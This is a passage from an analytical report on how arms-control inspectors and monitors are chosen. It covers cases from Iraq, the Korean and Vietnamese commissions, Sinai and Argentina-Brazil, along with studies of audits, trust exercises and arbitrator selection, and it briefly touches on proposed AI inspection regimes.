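The Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA. Its organizational plan, circulated the following April (United Nations, 2000), made most staff UN employees, who may not take instructions from any government. For extra expertise, UNMOVIC would keep a roster of people it had trained and give them UN contracts when it called on them. Blix would have to approve any expert a government supplied free of charge. According to the Arms Control Association, he also said he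 would throw out anyone he found working for "other agencies".

UNMOVIC kept all of UNSCOM's powers, so Iraq still had no right to refuse any inspector. The new rules protected Iraq by changing who employed the inspectors. The inspectorate also lost some experience under these rules, because former UNSCOM staff had to compete for the new jobs and about two thirds of UNSCOM's professionals had already left. By late 2000 UNMOVIC had 43 core staff from 20 countries and 23 trained inspectors on its roster, according to a United Nations (2000) report. Another 58 people were taking a month-long course.

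None of this persuaded Iraq to let the inspectors in. Aziz repeated in April 2000 that they would not return, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan*. They came back only in November 2002, when the United States was openly preparing for war. In less than four months they carried out about 730 inspections at some 400 sites. They found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, but they found that Iraq's new Al Samoud 2 missile exceeded the permitted range and oversaw the destruction of about 70 of these missiles. The UN withdrew the inspectors in March 2003, days before the invasion.

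### Do inspectors find more when nobody can veto them?

UNSCOM's results look impressive compared with the IAEA's before 1991, when Iraq could reject inspectors and ran a secret nuclear program in buildings that inspectors never visited. But the Security Council did much more than change the selection rules. It also gave inspectors the right to enter undeclared sites without notice, copy records, interview scientists and remove samples.

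Any competent team could have counted missiles and watched workers destroy shells. An Iraqi veto over inspectors would have mattered more for the biological program and VX, where inspectors had to catch inconsistencies in years of shifting Iraqi accounts. Iraq would have had strong reason to reject the inspectors who did this well, as Iran later did with enrichment experts. Losing them in, say, 1994 might have delayed Iraq's admission of July 1995. It would not have prevented Hussein Kamel's defection a few weeks later, which led Iraq to admit much more.

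Iraq had other ways to obstruct inspectors it couldn't reject. In June 1996, it turned a team away from a site the day after the Council demanded immediate access. Iraqi officials sat in on interviews, and some witnesses changed their accounts. Amorim's panel noted signs of diminishing returns in the later years, although UNSCOM's formal powers were as broad as ever. The lack of a veto probably helped UNSCOM keep its best people on the hardest questions, but Iraq could still withhold the answers.

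Iraq had no veto over UNMOVIC's inspectors either, so UNMOVIC's record doesn't settle the matter. It suggests that an inspectorate can rely less on experts lent by governments without reaching worse conclusions, since the Iraq Survey Group confirmed UNMOVIC's findings after the invasion. But by 2002 there was little left to find, and UNMOVIC had eight years of UNSCOM's files to work from.

### Did national experts cost the findings their credibility?

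The spying reports damaged UNSCOM. Butler, already under attack in the Council, announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term. Crossette (1999) wrote in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* that some officials feared the spying reports could also harm other UN disarmament work. Blix's recruitment plan was partly a response to the scandal.

Inspectors can count warheads correctly even if they pass secrets to a government, and UNSCOM's technical findings held up better than the organization did. Nearly three months after the first reports of spying, Amorim's panel accepted that UNSCOM and the IAEA had eliminated the bulk of Iraq's banned programs. The panel's conclusion is only modest support for the findings, because 14 of its 20 members came from those two bodies. The Iraq Survey Group's later work is stronger evidence.

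Iraq had stopped the inspections five months before the January reports, so the scandal did not end them, although there had already been accusations of American interference. The Council was also divided over what the findings should lead to, and more trustworthy inspectors would not have resolved that. The United States and Britain wanted Iraq to account for everything before the embargo ended, while Russia, France and China wanted to lift it and rely on monitoring.

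UNMOVIC's experience also shows that selection rules that reassure one side may not reassure the other. Blix's reforms, which included employing inspectors under UN contracts, answered the complaint that inspectors served Washington. By 2002, however, the American government was the one that most needed convincing, and the reforms did not address Vice President Cheney's dismissal of inspections as useless.

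Iraq was under sanctions and the threat of force, which makes it hard to measure the effect of any of these rules. The embargo gave Iraq a reason to cooperate, but also to resent the inspectors, because the embargo stayed in place while their questions went unanswered. In October 1994 Iraq threatened to stop cooperating unless the Council lifted the sanctions within days, according to the Washington Institute. American forces were gathering nearby when Iraq opened the presidential sites in 1998 and when it admitted UNMOVIC in 2002. Most states that accept inspections face neither pressure and would be unlikely to give up the right to refuse inspectors on the terms Iraq accepted after losing a war.

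## How have monitors fared when both sides had to accept them?

Neither side had won the Korean War when truce talks began in 1951, so neither could impose inspectors on the other as the Security Council later did on Iraq. The negotiators agreed that neutral countries acceptable to both sides would monitor the truce. This was an early version of dual approval, except that the two sides approved countries, and each country then picked its own officers.

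### Which countries were neutral?

North Korea and China proposed accepting as a monitor any country not directly fighting in Korea, according to *Commander in Chief, Far East (Ridgway) to the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, a cable from the American general who led the UN Command. Their delegate gave Czechoslovakia and Poland as examples, and said Switzerland, Sweden and Denmark would also qualify. The test was loose enough to include the Soviet Union, which was supporting North Korea and China but had not formally entered the war.

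*The Package Proposal*, Korean War Online's repost of the US Army's history of the talks, describes the dispute from the American side. On February 1, 1952, the UN Command nominated Sweden, Switzerland and Norway. Two weeks later the other side nominated Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union. The UN Command immediately accepted Poland and Czechoslovakia but refused the Soviet Union. Washington preferred to give no reason, but if pressed, its negotiators could mention that the Soviet Union was close to Korea and had been involved there before. A Communist spokesman insisted on logical reasons, according to *No Progress in Truce Talks*, a 1952 report in the New Zealand newspaper the *Press*.

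The UN Command offered to drop Norway if the other side dropped the Soviet Union. It also suggested abandoning the neutrality requirement and letting each side appoint any country it liked, including the two superpowers. North Korea and China accepted neither offer. Washington would accept Soviet inspectors but would not call them neutral. In April, when one session lasted only fifteen seconds, Ridgway authorized his staff to tell the other side that the UN Command could never accept the Soviet Union on the neutral commission.

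The Americans planned to settle the matter with a trade in which the UN Command would stop demanding limits on North Korea's airfields and the other side would drop the Soviet nomination. The armistice of July 1953 contained no airfield limits and named Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia as monitors. The UN Command therefore gave up a restriction on the other side's air power partly to get its way on who the monitors would be. This was a smaller concession than it seems, because Washington had already decided in January 1952 to drop the airfield demand if it became the last obstacle to a truce.

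*The Korean War Armistice Agreement* (1953) kept the Communist definition of neutral nations as those "whose combatant forces have not participated in the hostilities in Korea". This still included Poland, a Soviet ally, and Sweden, which had sent a field hospital to the South. The veto had excluded the most partisan candidate. Each side was comfortable with two of the four remaining countries and merely tolerated the others.

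### Two against two

The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission had to check that neither side brought in additional troops or weapons. Each side could rotate up to 35,000 soldiers a month and replace worn-out weapons piece for piece, but only through five named ports of entry in the North and five in the South. Ten inspection teams were stationed at these ports, and ten mobile teams waited near Panmunjom, where the talks had taken place, to investigate alleged violations elsewhere.

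Each pair of countries supplied half the officers on every team, and nobody had a casting vote. The armistice also discouraged dissent by treating a report from an individual member, rather than from the whole team, as "information only".

*Peace-keeping in the Korean Peninsula* (Jonsson 2009) draws on the accounts of officers who served on the commission. In the North, inspectors had to announce a visit to a railway station up to two hours ahead and usually found the station empty. If a train was there, the Swiss or Swedes asked to look inside, but the Poles and Czechoslovaks refused because the stationmaster had said it carried no military equipment. At Manpo, trains from China passed through a tunnel before reaching the inspectors, and crews could unload them there.

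In October 1953 the UN Command asked for a mobile team to visit Uiju airfield, where it believed North Korea was hiding jets brought in from China after the truce. The commission's Polish and Czechoslovak members doubted such a shipment was possible and delayed the team. When it arrived, its hosts drove it around the airfield for 25 minutes. The Swedes and Swiss saw camouflaged jets and asked for the aircraft logs, which would have shown when the planes had come, but were told the logs were secret. Their Polish and Czechoslovak colleagues argued that the logs were irrelevant because the complaint concerned only shipping containers. The team quarreled for days, and the commission never sent a report.

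The commission divided in the same way over complaints against the South. North Korea accused the UN Command of obstructing Red Cross workers in prisoner-of-war camps, and three teams investigated. The Poles and Czechoslovaks found the accusation justified, the Swedes and Swiss did not, and the commission submitted two reports. In Pusan harbor, a Swedish officer found 318 crates of grenade throwers that the UN Command had not reported. The Swedes and Swiss concluded that the weapons had arrived before the truce, and the other two delegations disagreed.

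In all three cases, each pair of countries sided with the government that had nominated it. The votes don't prove that both pairs were biased, because they would have looked the same if the Swedes and Swiss had been right every time. Much of the surviving testimony comes from the Swedes and Swiss, and Jonsson thinks it virtually impossible to establish whether they were objective. But a government could not tell from a two-two split whether the disagreement was honest or partisan, so the finding was of little use to it.

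The Polish and Czechoslovak delegations turned down UN requests for mobile inspections in the North six times between late November 1953 and mid-February 1954. Paul Mohn, a Swedish general on the commission, asked whether a side had to admit a violation before anyone could investigate it.

### Both sides close the door

The Americans and South Koreans also obstructed the commission, though their officials blamed its failure on the Communist members. From April 1954 the inspectors in the South could no longer see original documents and had to apply before each inspection. South Korea's government, which had refused to sign the armistice, organized mass demonstrations against the commission. The American military then confined the inspectors for their own safety. According to a Swiss report of February 1956, inspectors checked a southern port by flying over it in a helicopter with covered windows.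 An American officer opened the door slightly when they were over the relevant spot, the inspectors looked out, and the helicopter took them back to their compound.

Meanwhile, both sides rearmed. US intelligence estimated in early 1955 that North Korea had acquired more than 400 aircraft, including at least 150 MiG-15 jets. By the end of May, the UN Command had reported 16,141 movements of combat aircraft in and out of Korea, and the other side had reported none. South Korea began flying its own squadron of American jets in June. Jonsson considers rearmament the most serious violation that both sides committed.

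Gottfried Weilenmann, a Swiss member in 1953 and 1954, came to believe that both sides had wanted a weak, symbolic system from the start. The teams covered less than one percent of the land border and coastline. The northern ports of entry did not include Nampo, North Korea's main port, or Pyongyang's airport. The UN Command had agreed to some of the northern ports knowing that inspectors could not use them. Better-chosen officers would have seen little more at those ports.

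In 1954, Sweden and Switzerland asked whether the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission in Korea could be dissolved. The United States supported the idea. China opposed it and had some reason to, because the Polish and Czechoslovak inspectors were learning a good deal about shipping in the South. On May 31, 1956, the UN Command announced that it was suspending inspections in the South, and by June 12 every team had returned to Panmunjom. A year later, the UN Command also suspended the armistice's ban on new weapons.

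The commission continued without inspectors, evaluating figures that the two sides sent it. North Korea expelled the Czech delegation in 1993 and the Polish one in 1995, after communism had ended in both countries. North Korea had relied on the two countries being communist, and the armistice gave it no good way to replace them with friendlier members.

Some officers thought their presence had calmed both sides in the early months. Mohn judged that the truce had held better than expected, but he credited this mostly to the demilitarized zone, which kept the armies apart.

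### A third member in Vietnam

The governments that ended France's war in Indochina in 1954 also argued over who should supervise the ceasefire. They compromised on a three-member commission, which Clemson University describes as Communist Poland, anti-Communist Canada and neutral India, with India as chair. India could break a tie between the other two, while the commission in Korea had no tiebreaker.

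The tie-breaker didn't help in the field. According to the Government of Canada's *International Commission for Supervision and Control*, the inspection teams could act only by unanimous agreement, which they rarely reached right away. By the time a team agreed to inspect a ship or a site, nothing embarrassing was left to find. Both Vietnamese governments kept inspectors out of ports and airfields while illicit cargo was arriving. The Canadian account calls the effort to keep out weapons and troops "a complete failure" and concedes that no member state, including Canada, was absolutely neutral.

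The commission itself could publish a report over one member's objection. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that it did so in June 1962, when it issued a special report with a Polish dissent and an Indian rebuttal. The report criticized North Vietnam for supporting armed attacks in the South, and South Vietnam for accepting more American military aid than the ceasefire allowed. Neither government changed course. In March 1965 North Vietnam said it could not protect the commission from American attacks, and the seven teams based in the North left.

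The Paris agreement of January 1973 replaced this body with one more like Korea's. Hungary and Poland sat on one side, Canada and Indonesia on the other, and the agreement required unanimity. Canada had joined on condition that it could leave if the commission proved ineffective. It left after six months, and Iran replaced it. North Vietnam conquered the South in 1975.

The 1954 commission's one clear success was overseeing, in its early period, the withdrawal of French forces and the transfer of power in each half of the country. It had the same three members and the same rule of unanimity in the field as when it failed to stop weapons coming in. The difference was that everyone involved wanted the French to leave on schedule, whereas both Vietnamese governments wanted to rearm. This is the closest these cases come to a controlled comparison, but it is imperfect because an army leaving a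 city is much easier to observe than rifles arriving at night.

### One monitor that both sides wanted

Egypt and Israel also had a say in who monitored them. After their 1973 war, a UN force occupied a buffer zone in the Sinai Peninsula. Israel refused to let soldiers from Ghana, Indonesia, Poland and Senegal enter the territory it held, because those countries had no diplomatic relations with it. The UN objected but had to work around the restriction.

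In 1975 Egypt and Israel agreed to bring in as many as 200 American civilians, who ran watch stations and ground sensors near the Giddi and Mitla passes. Each country also kept its own surveillance station there, under American supervision. The Americans reported what they detected to both governments and to the UN.

Under their 1979 peace treaty, Egypt and Israel had to agree on which countries would supply a permanent UN force. The Soviet Union opposed the treaty, so the Security Council never created the force. Egypt, Israel and the United States instead set up the Multinational Force and Observers, which began work in April 1982. Egypt and Israel jointly appoint its director-general, who can invite troops only from countries that both governments accept.

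This veto nearly kept out Britain, France, Italy and the Netherlands. They had linked their offer of troops to a European declaration on Palestinian rights that Israel rejected, and Israel accepted them only after American diplomats worked out a formula. Israel objected to what their governments had said, much as Iran later removed IAEA inspectors over statements by their home countries. But Israel wanted the force because it was about to give up the rest of Sinai, so it had a reason to settle quickly.

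American civilian observers check compliance with the Egypt-Israel peace treaty's limits on troops and equipment at least twice a month, and within 48 hours if either government asks. A single director-general is responsible for the findings, so no committee has to vote on them. Egypt and Israel have not fought each other since signing the treaty. When Egypt wanted more troops in Sinai than the treaty allows, to fight militants there, it generally sought Israel's consent.

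### Rivals who inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil arranged to inspect each other without involving neutral countries. Both had run secret uranium enrichment programs, and in July 1991 they agreed to put all their nuclear material under a joint agency, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each government proposes inspectors from its own nationals, and a commission of two members from each country draws up the list. The agency's secretariat in Rio de Janeiro then sends Argentines to inspect Brazilian plants and Brazilians to inspect Argentine ones. The inspectors answer to the secretariat during the mission.

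A Brazilian inspector has good reason to examine an Argentine plant closely, but also to be fair, because Argentines will soon inspect Brazilian plants. An inspection team also has no national blocs that could deadlock it. Other governments don't have to rely on the two countries' findings alone, because the IAEA inspects the same material under a separate agreement with both countries and ABACC. Neither the IAEA nor ABACC has reported that either country diverted material to a weapon.

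The staffing rules do not deserve all the credit, because the two governments had opened their most sensitive buildings to each other before they worked out who would inspect them. Brazil's president visited Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and Argentina's president visited the Brazilian plant at Aramar in 1988, three years before the agency existed.

When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in October 1958, they had a plan from a conference of experts for roughly 170 control posts on land, plus ships, to detect explosions around the world. The Soviet Union wanted its own nationals to run the posts on its soil, with a few foreigners watching. The Western governments wanted few or no host-country nationals in the technical jobs, because they could trust a report of "no explosion" only if they trusted the person reading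 the seismograph.

Over the next two years the negotiators moved toward a mixed technical staff, with about a third from each nuclear side and a third from other countries. The same mistrust then resurfaced over who would run the system. The earlier plan had a single neutral administrator, but in March 1961 the Soviet delegation demanded three, one Western, one Soviet and one neutral, who could act only by agreement. The Western delegations saw this as a Soviet veto over every inspection. The Soviet Union resumed testing that September.

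The treaty they signed in 1963 avoided the problem by banning only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect with its own national technical means. It did not cover underground tests. Agreeing on a staffing formula had not brought the governments much closer to a treaty, though staffing was never the only obstacle. They were also far apart on how many inspections to allow each year.

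### Approval, unanimity or goodwill?

Joint approval can't by itself explain the failures, because the Sinai monitors had it too. The kind of monitor the parties approved seems to matter. In Korea, each side accepted the other's friends in return for having its own, which produced a team of opponents. Egypt and Israel both agreed to rely on the United States, which each needed for aid and weapons and did not want to deceive. A rule that both sides must approve every monitor can lead to either outcome. The Sinai outcome requires a third party that both sides trust, or at least depend on, and the two sides in Korea had no such country in 1952.

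Requiring unanimity did more obvious damage, because it kept the Korean teams from reporting on the jets at Uiju and the Vietnamese teams from reaching ships in time. Neither successful body makes opposing delegations agree before an inspector can act. A government designing a new inspectorate could therefore keep joint approval of the members and still let them inspect and report without a vote, or at least let a dissenting inspector's evidence count as more than information.

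Still, unanimity better explains why monitors did not record violations than why governments committed them. The other members of the Vietnam commission outvoted Poland in 1962, but the two sides carried on as before. The Korean armistice required both armies to stay at their 1953 strength, which neither wanted for long. Egypt got Sinai back and Israel got peace with its strongest neighbor, so both had a lot to lose if the arrangement collapsed. In these cases, the best predictor of how the monitors fared is whether the parties wanted the agreement kept.

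There are too few cases to properly separate the effect of goodwill from that of the rules, since the governments that wanted their agreement to last also wrote better rules. Inspectors can find violations without goodwill. UNSCOM uncovered much of Iraq's biological program against Iraq's wishes, but it had a Security Council mandate, and Iraq had no vote on where it went.

The missions in Korea, Vietnam and Sinai mainly monitored truces. Their observers counted soldiers, tanks and aircraft, which an ordinary army officer could do, so an objection to one officer did the team little harm. Only ABACC inspects for weapons, though the test-ban posts would have done so too. Weapons inspections depend much more on a few specialists, so the truce cases probably make joint approval look less harmful in this respect than it would be for weapons inspections.

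The Korean and Vietnamese commissions may also make mutual consent look worse than it would be for challenge inspections. They sat for years, which gave their members time to harden into blocs, whereas a challenge inspection team works for days. If both sides also approve each inspector individually, as one draft AI treaty proposes, the inspectors need not represent anybody. The Korean negotiators never tried this. They spent months deciding which countries would supply inspectors, then let those four governments choose the individuals.

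## Does it matter who chooses the inspector?

The disputes in Iran, Iraq and Korea had so many causes that it is hard to isolate the effect of who chose the inspectors. Researchers have also studied the question by counting inspection clauses in treaties, running a randomized trial with pollution auditors, comparing thousands of factory audits, staging mock inspections and watching people choose arbitrators in a laboratory. Only the pollution trial measured how findings change when the inspected party can no longer choose its inspector, and the trial changed several other things at the same time.

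### What negotiators have usually agreed to

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms control agreements. In April 2026 it invited about 60 professionals, researchers and students to analyze the data over two days, and two of the resulting write-ups deal with inspectors. Both count 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance, in treaties from 1959 to 2015. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, finds them in 31 agreements, and *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, finds them in 33. Neither explains the difference, but their percentages agree.

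Of the 99 mechanisms, 61 belong to bilateral agreements, and in 58 of those (95 percent) the two parties inspect each other. Among the 38 multilateral mechanisms, the parties inspect each other in 53 percent, a body created by the treaty inspects them in 26 percent, and an existing outside organization inspects them in 21 percent.

Part of the reason is that no one could arrange mutual inspections between every pair of members in a large treaty. A treaty with 100 members has 4,950 pairs, compared with one in a bilateral treaty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. That may well be true, but counting clauses can't test a claim about how governments react to findings.

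The pattern is different for challenge inspections. According to Chennery and colleagues, institutional bodies hold 9 of the 13 challenge mechanisms but only 21 percent of all mechanisms. About 43 percent of institutional mechanisms allow challenges, compared with 5 percent of party-on-party ones. They infer that an institution's credibility matters most when states are adversaries. This fits with what negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention feared, which was that an accuser would send its own spies. But Washington and Moscow also had less need for a challenge procedure because they had annual quotas.

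These are counts of treaty provisions, not of results. The mechanisms counted include both the chemical treaty's challenge procedure, which no state has ever used, and the INF Treaty's procedures, which the parties used hundreds of times. The average agreement has about three mechanisms, so a treaty with many types of inspection counts for more than a simple one. Neither team looked at who may object to an inspector. Both went on to recommend inspection systems for AI, but data like these are weak support for such recommendations.

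Institutional inspectors tend to get access to broader areas, while party-on-party inspectors get a closer look at particular items. Negotiators seem to have adjusted what inspectors may see depending on who the inspectors would be.

### When the inspected party hires the auditor

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays a private auditor, who is supposed to measure its emissions in three seasons of the year and report them to the state regulator.

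In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditors a flat fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings came close to the engineers'.

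At the plants that still hired their own auditors, the reports were often false. The auditors reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant. When the engineers took the same measurement, 59 percent did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed compliance. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, generally less than it cost to take the samples, so some auditors presumably didn't take them.

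The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once reported more violations at plants that had not chosen them, so the drop was not due to better auditors joining the scheme. Plants also responded by polluting less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them, including cutting off their electricity.

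The researchers introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plants. They argue that the changes depended on each other. If plants could still choose, they would keep hiring auditors known for leniency, even if engineers sometimes checked the work. If nobody checked the work, a plant could bribe whichever auditor it was assigned. There is some evidence that pay mattered separately, since auditors' pollution readings jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses for accuracy began. Some cheating continued even under the full package, with auditors placing 39 percent of their particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14 percent for the engineers.

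A state under inspection has less power over its inspectors than a Gujarat plant had over its auditor. Iran cannot hire a lenient inspector, and the IAEA keeps paying the ones Iran rejects. But a state that can reject anyone without giving a reason can get a similar result more slowly, by rejecting strict inspectors until mostly lenient ones remain.

Repeat visits like the engineers' are also rare in arms control. The closest example among the cases described earlier is Argentina and Brazil, where the IAEA inspects the same nuclear material as the two countries' joint agency. Most states would resist letting a second team into a sensitive plant two weeks after the first.

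### Which auditors find more?

Companies that buy from factories abroad often rely on private auditors to check working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzes nearly 17,000 such audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world. Audit teams reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when the team had less experience or training, when all its members were men, and when it had visited that supplier before.

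The result on payment agrees with the Gujarat trial and covers far more sites, in many countries. But the study was not an experiment, and nobody did a second inspection to check how many violations each factory really had. A supplier that pays for its own audit might run a better factory. A team on its second visit might find fewer violations because the managers had fixed what it found on the first.

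Even so, two of the findings have opposing implications for an inspectorate. Training and general experience seem to make auditors stricter, which supports the IAEA's complaint that Iran did disproportionate harm by removing the agency's most experienced inspectors. Familiarity with a particular site seems to make auditors more lenient, or at least less likely to find anything new. The inspectors Iran removed knew its enrichment plants well, so the agency would have lost both the benefit and the drawback of their familiarity.

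Knowing the site probably helps more at an enrichment plant than at a garment factory. An auditor can recognize a locked fire exit on the first visit, but someone who has never seen a plant's normal readings can't easily tell when they are odd. An inspectorate could get some of the benefits of both familiarity and a fresh perspective by pairing an inspector who knows the site with an equally skilled one who doesn't. It could not do this if the inspected state had rejected most of the skilled inspectors.

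### What makes inspectors confident?

Inspectors also have to decide how much to trust what the host tells them. Since 2007 Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which doesn't, have worked together on how outsiders could verify that a state was dismantling its warheads. Their working paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a December 2010 exercise in which Norwegians inspected a site at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The British hosts represented a fictional nuclear power called Torland and had instructions to put security first and to answer requests without volunteering anything.

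Friendly governments had picked competent inspectors for this exercise, but the inspectors still failed because their access was restricted. The Norwegians did not get design plans of the building, and the hosts described its purpose so vaguely that the two sides misunderstood each other. The inspectors could not work out how someone might sneak nuclear material out of the facility, and they left unsure how the operations they had discussed fitted into the dismantling process.

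Starting in 2013, the two countries and King's College London ran six further exercises to study trust. The participants were students from Britain, the United States, Russia, Germany, South Africa and Egypt. The King's researchers define confidence as a judgment based on evidence, and trust as a positive expectation about the other side's motives. In the scenario Brunts (2020) describes in a review of the researchers' book, inspectors arrive at a dismantling facility after a break in the chain of custody, the record of where an item has been and who has handled it. Nobody can go back and see what happened during the gap, so the inspectors and their hosts have to negotiate whether the explanation is good enough.

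*Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (Allen, Bowen and colleagues, 2016) reports on exercises in which students acted out a treaty between invented countries. It concludes that trust plays a "subtle but powerful role" in verification decisions, and that treating verification as purely technical would be dangerous. The paper describes its data, which came from questionnaires, interviews, focus groups and observation, as qualitative, and the exercises produced no estimate of how often trust leads inspectors to miss a violation. It also says that adversarial relationships and deliberate deception need further study. Governments fight over who inspects when those conditions are present, and students representing invented countries have little reason to be hostile to each other.

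The exercises do suggest a risk in letting the inspected party choose inspectors it likes. Norway and the United Kingdom warn that when hosts and inspectors get used to each other, one party may mistake its trust in the other for confidence in the process. A government can trust a rival a great deal and still have almost no ability to detect cheating. The two countries therefore hold that a verification system must produce high confidence whatever the level of trust, but choosing agreeable inspectors mainly raises trust.

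Trust can also be lost quickly. In 2010 and 2011 the United States and Britain ran their own exercise in dismantling a warhead under observation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* notes that the exercise showed how easily the participants' confidence could be disrupted. Inspectors whom both sides like would face the same problem the first time a host gave them a document that didn't match the one before.

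### When inspection reveals too much

The inspected state's fear of exposure can also prevent an agreement altogether. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) tries to explain why states so often pay for an arms race that a deal could spare them both. It argues that monitoring has to make a state's weapons visible enough to assure others that it is complying, but not so visible that the state becomes unsafe, and that often no level of monitoring does both. A Belfer Center seminar page, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, explains that the information used to monitor an agreement can also reveal other capabilities or targets.

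If the argument is right, an inspected state has reason to fear inspections even when every inspector is honest. Iran has made a version of this argument, claiming that inspection findings could guide the next air raid. The argument also implies that states may have to accept a weak inspection clause to get a treaty at all. In the basic model only one side arms, but Coe and Vaynman extend it to two in their online appendix and report that the main results still hold.

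Their theory is about how much a state reveals, and the choice of inspectors can change that. In an example with invented numbers, access is measured from 0 to 10. The requesting party needs access of at least 6 to believe a clean report, but the inspected party feels safe only up to 5, so they cannot agree. If neutral inspectors who will not pass on what they see replace the requesting party's officers, the inspected party might accept access of 7, and a deal at 6 or 7 becomes possible. But if the neutral inspectors are less skilled, the requesting party may want access of 8, and the two sides again cannot agree. A selection rule helps only if it reduces leaks by more than it reduces skill, and it has no effect on what the official reports reveal.

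Britain and Norway have worked on a technical way around the problem, called an information barrier. Their device measures radiation from an object that may contain plutonium and checks whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes exceeds an agreed threshold. It shows the inspector only whether the object passed. In principle, a spy would learn no more from it than a neutral scientist would, so the host would have less reason to care who the inspector was. The partners tested the device on real plutonium in 2012 and 2014, but they call it a research tool and say that using it in real inspections would be difficult. Both sides would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with it, and someone with the right skills would have to check.

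### Choosing by veto and ranking

Labor arbitration offers a well-tested way for two hostile parties to choose one person. The agency in charge commonly sends the union and the employer the same list of names, and each side strikes some and ranks the rest. *On the Selection of Arbitrators* (de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight, 2014) analyzes the usual version of this rule, called veto-rank. With seven names, each side strikes three and ranks the other four. The agency then appoints the person with the best combined ranking among those neither side struck. The two sides can strike at most six people, so at least one always remains.

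If both sides answer honestly, each gets an arbitrator from the middle of its own ranking or better, and no other candidate would have been better for both. But a side can sometimes do better by answering dishonestly. In a hypothetical inspection with five candidates, each side strikes two. The inspected party ranks them A, B, C, D, E, and the requesting party ranks them C, B, A, D, E. Both know that D and E are unqualified. If both are honest, they strike D and E, leaving A, B and C in a three-way tie that a lottery would settle.

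The inspected party can do better than a lottery. It expects the other side to strike D and E, so it strikes B and C to get A. The requesting party, reasoning the same way, strikes A and B to get C. If both try this, they eliminate all three qualified candidates, and the job goes to D, whom both ranked fourth.

de Clippel and colleagues prove that this is not a peculiarity of veto-rank. When both sides submit their choices at the same time and play strategically, no procedure can guarantee that each gets a candidate from the middle of its ranking or better and that no other candidate would suit both of them more. They propose taking turns instead. In their procedure, called shortlisting, one side picks three of the five names and the other appoints one of those three. The side that appoints will always find at least one of its own top three on the shortlist. The side that goes first can protect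 itself by listing its own top three, and it can often do better. In the example, the inspected party would list A, D and E, and the requesting party would appoint A. If the requesting party went first, it could get C in the same way, so the two sides would still have to settle who goes first.

In laboratory experiments with real stakes, participants using veto-rank answered untruthfully in most cases, many of them for strategic reasons. Shortlisting did better, although no arbitration agency was using it.

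Unions and employers disagree about some arbitrators, but both want someone competent who won't charge too much or take a year to decide. A study of New Jersey arbitration cases from 1980 found that the two sides' rankings partly overlapped. A state hiding a violation, by contrast, would rank inspectors in the reverse of the requesting party's order, with the least competent at the top. Veto-rank and shortlisting would then both select the middle candidate, whoever goes first, so the outcome depends on who wrote the list. The middle candidate will be good enough to find the violation if at least three of the five candidates are.

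### What a veto can cost

Vetoes can weaken an inspection team if generalists replace the vetoed specialists. In an invented example, a specialist has a 0.8 chance of detecting a certain violation and a generalist has a 0.4 chance. If inspectors work independently, two specialists both miss it with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, and two generalists both miss it with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. The team's chance of detecting the violation is therefore 0.96 with two specialists, 0.88 with one of each, and 0.64 with two generalists. Replacing both specialists with generalists makes the violation nine times as likely to go undetected.

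An inspected party with an unlimited veto can strike every specialist, leaving the inspectorate with a 0.64 chance. Under a cap, the result depends on how many specialists there are. If the list includes eight and the state may strike six people, at least two specialists remain and the inspectorate can still send a team with a 0.96 chance. With seven strikes, the best possible team has a 0.88 chance, and with eight the chance can fall to 0.64, the same as under an unlimited veto. Six strikes would usually be enough for an honest state that suspects two or three people of spying. If it suspected ten, it would have to admit some of them or rely on managed access.

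Sending more generalists is a poor substitute for sending specialists. Seven generalists would do slightly better than two specialists only if each had an independent chance of noticing the violation, and people with the same training tend to miss the same things. Suppose any generalist spots half of all violations with probability 0.8, and no generalist ever spots the other half. Each generalist still has a 0.4 chance overall, but two together have a chance of 0.48 instead of 0.64, and adding more can never raise it above 0.5. Specialists share blind spots too, so the figure of 0.96 for two specialists is also optimistic.

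Dual approval lets the requesting party refuse people too, which shrinks the list further. If each side independently approves half of 80 candidates, 20 get both approvals. If each side approves a quarter, only 5 get both.

Assuming that the two sides choose independently is optimistic, because the experience or nationality that makes a candidate attractive to the requesting party may alarm the inspected party. At worst, the two sides approve opposite halves of the list and nobody remains. If they approved the same half, 40 people would remain, but governments that agreed so closely would probably not need the rule.

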